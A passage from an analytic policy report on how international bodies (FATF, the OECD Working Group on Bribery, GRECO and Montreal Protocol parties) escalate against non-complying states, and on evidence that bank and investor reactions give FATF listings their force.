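The FATF has been slow to escalate against Myanmar. Myanmar agreed to an action plan in February 2020, and the last deadlines passed in September 2021. The FATF added Myanmar to the black list in October 2022 (Hello Banker, 2025), after 32 months under increased monitoring. South Africa completed its plan and left increased monitoring in the same length of time. Since blacklisting Myanmar, the FATF has asked for enhanced due diligence but not for countermeasures. In October 2026 it drew attention to the country's extensive fraud and cyber-scam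 operations, and said it would consider countermeasures if it saw no further progress by February 2027, more than five years after the plan's last deadlines. It also told governments not to let the extra checks disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or money that migrants send home.

In 2016 Iran committed to an action plan, and the FATF suspended its call for countermeasures. The plan's deadlines expired in January 2018, and in February 2020 the FATF restored the call in full. Iran reported three times in 2024 and again in August 2025, but the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* records no material change in the status of its plan. The FATF still wants Iran to criminalise terrorist financing and set up a system of targeted financial sanctions. The FATF's October 2026 call included four specific countermeasures, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes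 Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which reprints a notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. The FATF has issued statements on North Korea for more than a decade and still calls for countermeasures because the country has not corrected its faults.

The FATF has no stronger measure left to use against these two countries. It can repeat its call for countermeasures, make the call more specific and remain willing to ease the measures if they reform, but it cannot force either government to act. Both already faced severe sanctions over their nuclear programmes, so the added harm from countermeasures was probably small compared with what reform would have required of them. The condition that Downs and colleagues set for penalties was therefore unlikely to hold.

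Even when countermeasures change nothing in the targeted country, they can help by reducing the illicit money that reaches banks elsewhere, much like the incapacitation at the top of Braithwaite's pyramid. The FATF also depends on national governments for this protection. According to National Law Review, the binding requirements on American banks come from US law and sanctions, and an FATF listing only informs how a bank assesses its risks.

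## Escalation procedures in anti-bribery, anti-corruption and ozone agreements

The FATF's strongest measures affect a country through other countries' banks, while three other groups of governments escalate against lagging states by different means. The OECD Working Group on Bribery can warn businesses about companies from a country. The Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) can only criticise a government, by letter, in person and finally in public. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can help a state pay for compliance or suspend its rights under the treaty.

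### The Working Group on Bribery

If a country keeps failing to carry out the Anti-Bribery Convention, the Working Group can choose from eleven measures, which the OECD lists in its monitoring guide. It can:

- demand more frequent reports, up to one at every meeting;
- appoint a few members to follow the country's progress;
- send a letter from its chair to the responsible ministers;
- invite the country's ambassador to a plenary;
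- ask for an action plan;
- send a technical mission to discuss solutions with officials;
- send a high-level mission, usually including the chair, to meet ministers;
- issue a public statement of concern;
- warn publicly that companies from the country may need closer checks;
- put a neglected recommendation on an online list of high priorities;
- stop the country from advancing to the next phase of monitoring.

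A country that the Group holds back in this last way remains under review, but the OECD identifies it as a "non-complying" member. The Group can also repeat an evaluation, focusing on the most serious faults.

The measures become roughly harsher down the list, but the Group can use them in any order and invent others, so strictly speaking it has no escalation ladder. The only precondition is that a country should receive a confidential warning at a plenary before the warning about companies. This flexibility lets the Group fit its response to the reason a country is behind, but a government cannot tell what will follow if it does nothing, or when. A country that misses an FATF deadline can look up the next step.

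The Group used many of the milder measures at a single plenary in March 2025, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). It agreed to write to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain about unfinished reforms. It invited Denmark's ambassador to the next plenary because Denmark was late with two follow-up reports, and asked Germany for an expedited report on corporate liability. The members monitoring Hungary assessed its revised action plan positively. Other parties raised concerns about an American order pausing enforcement of the US foreign bribery law. With so many rich democracies on the agenda, a letter or an extra report probably carries little stigma, which makes it easy for the Group to agree on these measures but also easy for a government to ignore them.

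### Four countries in 2025

In 2011 the Working Group recommended that Switzerland protect private-sector employees who report foreign bribery. Parliament rejected a draft law in March 2020, and every later attempt failed. Swiss law also caps the fine for a company convicted of foreign bribery at 5 million francs. In July 2022 the Group publicly threatened to start preparing a high-level mission that December unless Switzerland took concrete steps on both points (OECD, 2022). Switzerland did not, but the Group gave it more time. In June 2023 the Group said it expected two bills before December 2024 (OECD, 2023).

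When the mission finally went to Bern on 16 and 17 June 2025, no bill on either subject was under way, according to the OECD's *Switzerland should promptly adopt legislative reforms to protect private sector whistleblowers* (2025). The delegation met the justice minister, the attorney general and senior members of the parliamentary committees that handle such laws. Including parliamentarians made sense because parliament had blocked the reform, and another letter to a minister would have achieved little. According to Swissinfo, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat said the talks had identified ways to meet the Group's expectations.

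MLex's *Switzerland risks diminished role in foreign-bribery enforcement, OECD group says* (2025) notes that observers typically regard a high-level mission as a serious step. Its effect must be weaker when it arrives two and a half years after the date in the original threat. Switzerland is an unusual target, because the delegation praised it as one of the most active prosecutors of foreign bribery. Its problem is weak laws despite active enforcement, the opposite of the good laws and weak results that Malaysia's FATF evaluation found.

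The Group held a high-level mission to Poland by video in November 2020. Seven months later, according to the OECD's *Poland's lack of progress in implementing reforms* (2021), Poland had still not changed its law on corporate liability or raised the fines for companies. In December 2024 the Group found that Poland had not carried out the vast majority of the recommendations from its 2022 evaluation, and asked it to draw up an action plan urgently.

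Some of the delay was beyond the government's control. In July 2024 parliament passed a law to make the election of most members of the National Council of the Judiciary independent of politicians, but it was not in force because the president had sent it to the Constitutional Court. The OECD (2024) also points out faults that were the government's own: the justice minister was still also the chief prosecutor, and the foreign ministry seemed uninterested in detecting foreign bribery. Poland presented its plan in March 2025. The Group judged it insufficient and asked for a new version by June with specific actions and timelines.

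The Group accepted Mexico's action plan at the same meeting. In 2022 it had complained in a public statement that Mexico had not concluded a foreign bribery case in twenty years (OECD, *Mexico should urgently address long-standing concerns over foreign bribery enforcement*, 2022). The plan covered whistleblower protection and corporate liability, but better laws alone will not produce investigations, and the Group noted with concern that Mexico had none into foreign bribery in March 2025. Mexico had to report by December 2025 on both the plan and enforcement, after which the Group could consider further measures.

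The mission to Lima, Peru, on 21 and 22 January 2025 responded more to new developments than to a missed deadline. Since 2023, some prosecutors in the team investigating bribery linked to Brazil's Lava Jato corruption scandal had faced disciplinary proceedings and criminal inquiries. Politicians had also proposed replacing the National Board of Justice with a new school for magistrates. The OECD's *Peru must enhance protection for prosecutors and judges against potential political interference* (2025) describes these steps as a threat to Peru's ability to investigate foreign bribery at all. The delegation met the heads of the cabinet, the judiciary and Congress.

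Peru promised to address the concerns and sent representatives of its ministries, courts and prosecutors to report progress in mid-2025, according to *PCM* (2025), from the Peruvian state news agency Andina. The Group's next evaluation of Peru is due in December 2026. Because the Group can choose its measures freely, it could send a mission while the proposals were still under debate instead of waiting until a report was due.

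The Group used an action plan again in December 2025, this time for Colombia, which had gradually stopped taking part in the Group's work. Colombia has a year to present a plan for five priority recommendations, according to the OECD. This seems a weak response to a government that has stopped engaging, since an action plan suits one that is willing to talk but has not set dates.

### The warning against Türkiye

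On 9 July 2026 the Group announced that Türkiye's failures might require closer checks on Turkish companies by their business partners, development banks and other governments. *Turkey gets rare OECD due-diligence warning over long-term anti-bribery failings* (Boguslawski, 2026) calls this step uncommon.

Türkiye joined the Convention in 2000 and has not convicted anyone of foreign bribery in the 26 years since. By the time of Türkiye's 2024 evaluation, the Group knew of 23 allegations against Turkish people or companies. The authorities had not investigated 15, had closed six without charges, and had lost the other two in court. By its 2026 follow-up report, Türkiye had fully carried out 10 of the Group's 71 recommendations, partly carried out 12 and left 49 undone, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Asya (*OECD'den Türkiye'ye rüşvet uyarısı*).

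The Group will withdraw the warning once it decides that Türkiye has effectively addressed the problems behind it, and the Group must then explain its decision. The OECD (2026) names five areas of concern, including gaps in corporate liability, poor detection and the lack of any real effort to prosecute. Türkiye must report on the priority recommendations by December 2026. The conditions for lifting the warning are less precise than those in an FATF action plan, so a government will have to ask the Group how many investigations would be enough.

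### GRECO's letters and missions

GRECO has nearly 50 member states, including the United States, and reviews how they prevent corruption among their politicians, judges, prosecutors and police. After a visit and a report much like those in the other reviews, the country has about 18 months to report what it has done about the recommendations. GRECO then adopts a compliance report, in which it classes each recommendation as implemented, partly implemented or not implemented.

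The deadline for a state's response can be extended. GRECO adopted its report on Monaco in June 2024 and expected an answer by the end of 2025. It later extended the deadline to 31 May 2026 and postponed its own review to November 2026, according to News.mc.

If GRECO finds a country's overall compliance unsatisfactory, it opens a special procedure that requires the head of the country's delegation to report again, usually within a year. If progress is still poor, GRECO's president writes to the head of delegation, then the chair of the committee of member governments that oversees GRECO writes to the country's ambassador, and then the Secretary General of the Council of Europe writes to the foreign minister. GRECO can also send a high-level mission. Finally, the committee can publicly state that the country has not done enough, after giving it a chance to comment.

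GRECO also has a faster procedure for countries where a reform threatens to weaken safeguards against corruption. It used this procedure to visit Slovakia in February 2025, outside the normal cycle, much as the Working Group did with Peru.

GRECO planned high-level missions in 2025 to Denmark, Türkiye and Poland, all of which were also in difficulty with the Working Group on Bribery. Leblanc reports in *Council of Europe report welcomes progress in fight against corruption in Poland* that Poland had to send GRECO a progress report by 30 November that year. Because the two bodies examine different things, the overlap probably reflects how these governments handle reviews, or weaknesses in their justice systems that affect both reviews, more than the strictness of either body.

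The missions have had little visible effect in Türkiye. In September 2026 GRECO found that the country had still not carried out most of GRECO's recommendations, according to Euronews' *GRECO* (2026). GRECO publicly declared Belarus non-compliant in 2019, after its government failed to act on recommendations and refused to let GRECO publish its reports. Belarus had little to lose because it was not a member of the Council of Europe and its government showed little concern for its reputation among the members.

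### Self-reporting under the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on a non-compliance procedure in 1990, adopted it in final form in 1992 and revised it in 1998. The procedure can start in three ways. One state can submit a complaint about another. The treaty's secretariat can take up a problem it notices in a state's annual data if the state does not resolve it, normally within three months. Or a state can report itself by writing to the secretariat that it cannot fully comply despite its best efforts in good faith, and explaining what has prevented it.

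The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, ten parties chosen from different regions for two-year terms. The Committee asks for information, looks for the causes of the failure and, if the state invites it, can gather facts on the state's territory. It keeps in contact with the fund that pays for developing countries' conversion to other chemicals. It seeks an amicable solution that respects the treaty. The state concerned can take part in the discussion, but not in drafting or adopting the Committee's recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties, where every party has a seat, decides the case.

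The parties have agreed on three kinds of response:

- **Assistance**, such as help with collecting data, training, technology and money.
- **Cautions**, which warn the state of what may follow if it does not return to compliance.
- **Suspension** of rights and privileges under the treaty, including those that concern trade, production and funding.

Suspension could be costly because the Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and a state that lost its trading rights would be in much the same position. In a typical decision, the parties combine the responses. They record a schedule of yearly cuts agreed with the state, support funding for it, and caution that they may cut off its supply of the chemical if it misses the schedule. The schedule serves the same purpose as the FATF's action plans, but the peers also help to pay for it.

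Russia was the first major test of the ozone agreement's non-compliance procedure. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1 January 1996. In May 1995 the Russian prime minister asked the other parties for several more years because the economy was in crisis and the factories had not converted. Russia had not meant to start the procedure, but the Implementation Committee treated the request as a self-report.

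In December 1995 the Meeting of the Parties concluded that Russia would be in breach from the following month. It supported international funding for Russia, on condition that Russia supplied data and settled any problems with the Committee. It also limited Russian exports of the chemicals. Russia objected, but the parties adopted the decision anyway. Because Russia was classed as an industrialised country, it could not draw on the treaty's own fund for developing countries. The money came instead from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, and from donor governments, which contributed through the World Bank to the cost of closing the factories. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, five years late.

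Russia received money and five more years after breaking a deadline that others had met at their own expense. On those terms alone, any government could delay on purpose and plead poverty. But the limits on exports reduced what Russia could gain by selling CFCs to countries whose own factories had closed, and the link between funding and data gave it a reason to cooperate with the Committee. The parties thus addressed both possible reasons for Russia's delay, inability and advantage, without having to settle which mattered more. Because they used money and restrictions together, we cannot tell from this case which had the greater effect.

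### States that cannot comply and states that will not

| | Working Group on Bribery | GRECO | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts the procedure** | The Group, after an evaluation or follow-up report | GRECO, after a poor compliance report | The state itself, another party or the secretariat |
| **Who decides** | The 46 parties | The plenary; a committee of member governments for a public statement | The Meeting of the Parties, on the Implementation Committee's advice |
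| **Can the accused state block the decision?** | No | No, but it has been able to withhold its reports from publication | No |
| **Help offered** | Advice and technical missions | Advice; the Council of Europe runs separate support projects | Advice, training, technology and money |
| **Last rung** | Warning about the country's companies; no advance to the next monitoring phase | Public statement | Suspension of treaty rights, including trade |

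A state that cannot comply is best off under the Montreal Protocol. It can come forward before the deadline, as Russia did, and its explanation becomes the basis for a schedule and a request for funds. Under the Convention or in GRECO, it can describe its difficulties in its reports and receive advice, but the reviewers have no money to offer. The lack of funding matters less for changing laws than for enforcing them. Switzerland can raise a limit on fines and Poland can separate the posts of justice minister and chief prosecutor without a grant, but a poor country that has to train specialist prosecutors and pay for long investigations abroad may well need one.

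Domestic opposition needs a different response. The Swiss government could not make parliament pass a law, so neither money nor a threat against the government would have dealt directly with the obstacle. A mission that meets members of parliament at least puts the argument to the people who will vote. The Swiss experience is discouraging, though, because the Group was still asking for the same law fourteen years after the first recommendation.

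Each group can put pressure on a state that refuses to comply only through what the group controls or what others will do on its behalf. The parties to the Montreal Protocol supply the chemicals and much of the funding, so their threat is strong against a state that wants to trade with them but weak against one that makes everything it needs. The Working Group depends on banks and business partners to act on its warning, and they are free to ignore it. GRECO has only its members' disapproval, which works on governments that value their standing in the group but failed with Belarus.

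The three groups are also slow, since none has a deadline for moving from criticism to its final step. A country with very poor FATF ratings can be on the grey list about 16 months after its evaluation, but Türkiye had been a party to the Convention for 26 years before the Group warned businesses about its companies. A government that delays to gain an advantage can therefore expect years of letters and visits before it faces any consequences.

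## How banks and investors give the lists their force

Governments work hard to stay off the FATF's grey list, even though the FATF attaches no legal penalty to it and does not ask banks to apply extra checks to the countries on it. The usual explanation is market enforcement, meaning pressure from banks, investors or trading partners who react to a rating or list. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that a public list can work this way if its publisher is a credible judge and the countries on it compete for capital. Banks and investors may then restrict a listed country's access to money, which gives its government a reason to reform.

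### From a public list to a closed account

The lists first take effect in banks' software. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), many banks automatically screen payments against tables of country risk, which they typically update only when the FATF publishes its official statement. After an update, a payment that used to go through automatically may have to wait for an employee to check it, which makes it slower and more expensive.

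After each FATF statement, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit advises American banks to consider the risks of the countries named. Banks take this as a call for enhanced due diligence and fear fines if they skip it (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, 2016). Fines by US regulators peaked at $15 billion in 2014, when BNP Paribas alone paid $8.9 billion for breaching American sanctions.

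Each bank then has to decide whether a customer is still worth keeping. In simplified form, the cost of the risk that a customer brings is

C = D + p(D) × F

where D is what the bank spends on checks, F is the cost of a penalty, and p(D) is the chance of a penalty, which falls as the bank checks more. The bank chooses the D that makes C as small as possible. A listing raises p at every level of D, so even the cheapest choice now costs more, and the bank closes the account if it no longer earns enough to cover this. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank for which enhanced checks added between £7,000 and £20,000 to the cost of a relationship that normally cost at most £2,400 to maintain. To cover that, the account would have to earn about four to nine times as much. A large foreign bank may bring in that much business, but a small one in a poor country probably won't.

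Many of these accounts belong to other banks. A bank that cannot make payments in a foreign country uses a correspondent, a bank that makes them for it. If a firm in Nairobi buys computer processors from a supplier in California, its bank may have to send the payment through a correspondent in London. If the London bank closes the account, the Nairobi bank has to find another route, which is often longer and costlier. Foreign lenders may also cut the credit they offer to local banks and importers. This should make borrowing more expensive, but that is an inference, because the main studies measure how much money moves, not interest rates.

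The firms and banks that lose money complain to their own government. La Trobe University (2024) describes cases in which business and civil society used the threat of economic harm to press governments to meet FATF standards. According to Morse's 2022 book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, industry groups and policymakers in the Philippines and Thailand pushed for reform because they feared the lists. This pressure gives a finance minister who wants a new law allies against opponents at home. When the OECD wrote to Switzerland about whistleblowers, no comparable group of firms had money at stake.

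### The list of 2000 to 2006

In its early years the FATF relied on peer review, and its members explicitly rejected a blacklist. But in 2000 it began to publish a list of Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories, which included 21 countries by Nershi's (2024) count. FATF members warned their banks about each listed country or imposed other sanctions until the FATF judged that the country complied. The FATF removed the last country in 2006. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of a listing concentrated minds like "a gun to the head". Nershi credits the listing process with the nearly universal adoption of the FATF's standards.

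The list clearly frightened governments, but it is much less clear that it cost them money. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) reviews the research. Robert Kudrle found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. Farias and de Almeida found that foreign direct investment in listed Latin American and Caribbean countries fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of GDP, in a sample with seven listed countries. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no consistent effect on capital flows, which the EU Tax Observatory calls a "stigma effect", across 126 countries.

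One reason may be that banks had less to fear in the early 2000s, when regulators enforced money laundering rules less strictly. The list is also a poor test of market enforcement, because other governments were applying pressure too. Nauru, for example, gave in after its listing, but it also faced an American embargo. The early list therefore shows that the FATF could move governments with a public list and the backing of powerful members, but not that market pressure made them comply.

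### Estimates of the damage

Later studies had better data, and the listing procedure they examined has been more regular since 2010. The four main studies all found a loss, but their estimates of its size differ widely. The payment data come from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

| Study | Sample | What it measured | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
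| Collin and colleagues | Countries on the SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | Number of customer payments | 7–10 per cent fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Banks' cross-border liabilities | About 15–16 per cent lower |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows | Lower by 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |
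| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed, 2000–2024 | Bank and capital inflows | Lower by 1.3–2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |

Collin and colleagues come closest to observing what banks do, because they counted actual payment messages. However, they could not see the value of the payments, or where a payment ended up if it crossed several countries. They found only limited evidence that trade or other flows suffered. They had expected payments to fall most from countries with strict supervision, where banks have most to fear from their regulators. Instead, payments from countries with weak controls were more likely to fall, which fits badly with the idea that fines drive the whole process. By contrast, *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) finds that money laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than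 in developing countries with weak enforcement.

Kida and Paetzold's estimate, a quarterly fall in inflows of 7.6 per cent of GDP, is hard to believe at face value. Only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. If the estimate is right, a notice without legal force can reduce inflows as much as a severe financial shock. The quarters around a listing made up only 0.7 per cent of the data, and the estimate ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 per cent depending on how many quarters the researchers counted as part of the event.

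Lagarda and Verastegui, who studied more listed countries over a longer period, put the loss at a third of that figure or less. Over a year it comes to around 1 per cent of GDP, still a serious loss for a poor country. Bank inflows fell by about 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, compared with 0.9 per cent in advanced ones.

They also found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list, probably because a bank that has closed a correspondent account must pay again to set one up. This weakens the incentive to reform, because the FATF cannot make banks return even if it ends its monitoring as soon as a country finishes its action plan.

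### Whether the list is the cause

The FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions deter investors even without a listing. A simple comparison of listed and unlisted countries would therefore overstate the harm done by the list. Timing is also a problem, because banks may guess the result during the evaluation and leave early. Kida and Paetzold found that capital outflows surged a few quarters before the announcement.

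All four studies try to address this, mainly by comparing each country with itself over time and controlling for other influences. Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method that picked its controls from 2,842 candidate variables, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. Such controls can account only for measured influences.

Lagarda and Verastegui have the best estimate so far of how a FATF listing affects a country's inflows. They estimated the trend in each country's inflows before and after the quarter in which it was listed, and looked for a sudden break between them. Weak courts and poor supervision do not suddenly get worse on the day the FATF meets, so a break at that point probably comes from the listing. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of quarterly GDP. If some banks had already left, the full effect would be larger. But a government that fails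 an evaluation may well fall into some other crisis in the same quarter. They also tested for false positives by moving the listing date, but only to other quarters in which the FATF issued statements.

Case-Ruchala and Nance strongly challenged the case for market enforcement in 2024. They first reproduced the result of Morse's model. Gaps in the data had reduced Morse's 47 listed countries to ten, so they dropped the control variables and ran the model on all 47, plus 88 countries that had never been listed. The estimated loss shrank to about 2 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They then used a newer method, designed for countries that enter the list at different times, and found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Lagarda and Verastegui cite this work as a warning that the results depend on which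 countries researchers include.

Their result does not rule out a loss, because their estimates are very imprecise. For bank liabilities, the range runs from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent and includes Morse's 15 per cent. Their interviews with compliance specialists are more convincing. Banks screen customers against dozens or hundreds of lists, and they buy detailed data on individual clients that tells them much more than a country's name does. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes a questionnaire of 107 questions for assessing other banks. Nine of the questions mention the FATF, but none is about its lists.

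Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that the lists work because governments believe they will cause damage, whether or not they do. A finance minister who expects to lose investors will push for reform before anyone has measured a loss. On the evidence as a whole, listing seems likely to reduce inflows modestly, at least in poorer and more open economies, and governments probably fear a larger loss than they suffer. That fear can create much of the pressure to reform, but it may fade if finance ministries notice that some listed countries lose little.

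Morse also links listing to faster legal reform, particularly laws against terrorist financing. This is limited evidence for market pressure, because a listed country's action plan may require such a law, so pressure from peers, banks or both may have led to the reform. The data may also leave out the list's greatest successes, because a government that reforms to avoid a listing never appears among the listed countries.

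*No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, studies the FATF's evaluations rather than its lists, using the fact that countries are evaluated at different times. After an evaluation, the authorities detected 37 per cent more money laundering cases, which suggests that the review itself has some effect. Stronger policies also raised foreign direct investment by 8 per cent and cut bilateral trade by 4 per cent, mostly in goods that launderers can easily use. The researchers found no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking, which produce much of the laundered money.

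### The costs for others

A bank that stops serving a country to save on checks makes little distinction between launderers and everyone else. Charities have reported that cautious banks make it harder for them to send money abroad, and money transfer companies in the United States, Britain and Australia have lost their bank accounts, according to Collin and colleagues. Migrants depend on such companies to send wages home. The FATF's lists are only one cause, since banks were also reacting to fines and the rising cost of checks in general.

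Poor countries carry most of the burden. Collin and colleagues found listing rates as high as 40 per cent among countries with an income per person below $20,000. Some governments also use the standards against their critics, citing the FATF's demands to justify laws they already wanted. ECNL (2026), a European centre for non-profit law, describes authoritarian governments that abuse rules against money laundering and terrorist financing to pressure civil society, and wants banks to use their influence to resist this abuse.

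Many of the countries under pressure had no part in writing the rules. The FATF has only 38 member countries and territories in a network of more than 200, and none of the countries now on the grey list is a member. They belong to regional bodies that send delegates to FATF meetings, but the members take the final decisions.

The FATF has responded partly by making exceptions. It allows most of the least developed countries a longer observation period, and its call for action on Myanmar includes protection for aid and remittances. It has also invited countries without a seat, including Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica, to attend as guests. Nigeria first did so in October 2025, at the plenary that took it off the grey list.

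These changes affect which countries the FATF lists and who takes part in its discussions, but they do not change banks' incentives. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for missing one launderer, but they do not penalize it for turning away a hundred honest customers. The FATF can ask banks to be proportionate, but as long as national regulators punish only missed launderers, many banks will choose to turn away honest customers rather than risk a fine.

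### Why it works in banking

Market enforcement depends on features of international banking, and a list of states lagging on AI safety would need a substitute for them. One such feature is that every state needs the service that banks control. A government may not care what the FATF thinks, but its importers still have to pay foreign suppliers, usually in dollars or euros. Lagarda and Verastegui found larger losses in countries that were more open to trade and capital, as one would expect if this dependence gives the lists their force. North Korea and Iran, already cut off by sanctions, had little access to international banking left to lose.

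Private firms also have to pay attention to the list. Banks do so because their regulators refer to it and can fine them. This is the biggest difference between the FATF and the OECD Working Group on Bribery. A bank manager who overlooks the Group's warning about Turkish companies probably risks much less than one who misses a change to the FATF's black list.

A listed country has few ways around the banks. The bank in Nairobi can look for a new correspondent outside London, but most of the banks able to move dollars or euros answer to regulators in FATF member countries. Informal money transfers and stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, can bypass these banks. Lagarda and Verastegui could not observe these channels and warn that some payments may have moved there. Kida and Paetzold looked for signs of such a shift in the unexplained part of countries' international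 accounts and found an increase too small to account for the fall in inflows. Their data end in 2017, before stablecoins became common, so it may be easier to bypass the banks now.

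## What peer pressure achieves without penalties

Banks do not enforce peer reviews of foreign bribery and human rights. A government that does badly in one faces criticism, more reports and perhaps an awkward visit from its peers. The effect of this pressure depends on the outcome researchers measure. Public ratings have often led governments to pass laws. The evidence that reviews lead governments to apply their laws is patchier, and few studies have tested whether the people those laws address then changed their behavior.

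### Promises and laws

The US State Department has graded other governments on their efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. It sorts them into tiers, with a watch list just above the lowest. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the annual report covered them, and also more likely to do so if they were on the watch list.

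Money played some part in this. The United States can withhold certain kinds of aid from countries in the lowest tier, although presidents often waive the penalty. Under a 2008 law, a country that is on the watch list two years in a row drops to the lowest tier unless it gets a waiver. A government on the list might therefore pass a trafficking law to protect its aid, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of criticism from that of the threat to aid. A new law is also weak evidence that trafficking itself has fallen. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) calls it an open question whether such ratings reduce trafficking.

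The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking compared how countries regulate companies and carried no penalty. *The Power of Ranking* (2019), by Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, found that governments changed their regulations in response to the public ranking, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to do so. The paper used data on reforms, media coverage, a case study of India and an experiment with American portfolio managers. India made a long effort across several ministries and rose from 142nd place in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

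Governments cared about the ranking partly because they expected investors to read it, so here too the pressure was not purely social. The Bank also mostly recorded what the law required of a standard company, so a government could raise its rank by amending the rules that the Bank counted, even if nothing changed at the licensing office.

The ranking's influence helped to end it. The Bank suspended publication in August 2020 because of irregularities in the data, and later calculated that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition, not 78th. It discontinued the ranking in September 2021, after outside lawyers reported that senior leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position. Governments that care about a ranking have a reason to lobby the people who compile it, and an organisation that depends on those governments for money may find it hard to refuse them.

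In the Universal Periodic Review, every member of the United Nations takes its turn to answer for its human rights record. Other governments make recommendations, and the government under review states which ones it accepts. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied these exchanges in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018) and found that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but also more likely to accept recommendations from them. Acceptance is only a promise, so this finding does not show whether anyone's rights improved.

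The finding complicates the usual worry that peers go easy on their friends. Friendly examiners may overlook some faults, but they have little reason to exaggerate, so a government will find it harder to dismiss their criticism than a rival's, which it can put down to hostility. This is a modest argument for letting a country have a say in who examines it, as the OECD does.

### Laws applied

By the end of 2024, 16 of the 46 parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention had never reported a conviction or sanction for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting international corruption* (2026). Since 1999, the parties together had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings, or about 41 a year, which is fewer than one per party. They had imposed another 201 sanctions in administrative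 and civil proceedings. The OECD has since released data up to the end of 2025, so the totals may now be higher.

Enforcement against individuals has slowed, from roughly 30 new criminal sanctions a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024, but enforcement against companies has sped up. BijzonderStrafrecht.nl's *OECD Working Group on Bribery 2021 Annual Report* counts 245 companies sanctioned by the end of 2020, so the parties sanctioned about 17 a year over the next four years, compared with 11 a year before. The OECD suggests that prosecutors now use settlements without a trial more widely. It also found that the number of open investigations had hardly changed, which makes a surge in new cases unlikely.

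A party that has imposed no sanctions may have few cases to find, and is not necessarily shielding its companies. In *Transnational Legal Spillover*, Acorn and Allen found that exporting more to very corrupt countries raised the odds that a country would enforce its foreign bribery law. Once they accounted for this exposure, an American case against a foreign company no longer predicted enforcement by that company's home country. Small exporters can therefore cite a lack of cases, but Türkiye cannot, because it has 23 known allegations and no convictions.

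The OECD's third round of reviews is the best test of whether peers can raise enforcement. The first two rounds covered legal texts and their application. The third, which began in 2010, examined how each country had handled particular bribery cases. According to Jensen and Malesky, the parties opened 80 new investigations in the four years before the third round and 150 in the four years after. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, counted 259 cases that the parties enforced from 2005 to 2009 and 641 from 2010 to 2014.

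Enforcement rose when the reviews became stricter in both comparisons, but this doesn't show that the reviews were the cause. A few countries, led by the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, accounted for most of the enforcement. In 2013 the OECD's secretary-general acknowledged that more than half of the parties had little or no enforcement. If the reviews raised enforcement, they did so mainly where prosecutors were already willing to act.

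More recent reviews show the same gap between law and practice. Between its 2013 review and the next one, Belgium gave prosecutors more time to bring bribery cases, extended companies' liability and protected whistleblowers. In that time its courts convicted only five individuals, and no company faced sanctions, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery*. Spain had fully carried out 15 of the 70 recommendations it received in 2022, partly carried out 21 and left 34 undone, according to National Law Review's *Spain's Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025).

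Sometimes a neglected detail of the law causes the failure. The National Law Review describes a follow-up review in which the Working Group criticised a law that allowed five years to prosecute a company but 15 to prosecute an individual. In one case, individuals faced prosecution after the time limit for charging their company had expired.

Governments fall short in the same way on corruption at home. OECD countries score 63 per cent for the strength of their anti-corruption and integrity rules but only 44 per cent for putting them into practice, according to Calea Europeană's *Raportul OCDE privind combaterea corupției și integritatea 2026* (2026). Only about a quarter of them track whether they are carrying out their anti-corruption strategies. An outside review can at least supply this monitoring where governments do not do it themselves.

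### Bribery by foreign companies in Vietnam

Stricter reviews could make bribery appear to fall simply by making companies afraid to admit it. In an annual survey of businesses in Vietnam, about 26 per cent of firms from Convention countries skipped a direct question about bribes before the third round began, and 33 per cent skipped it afterwards. Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list experiment, a technique that lets people report an embarrassing act without admitting to it individually.

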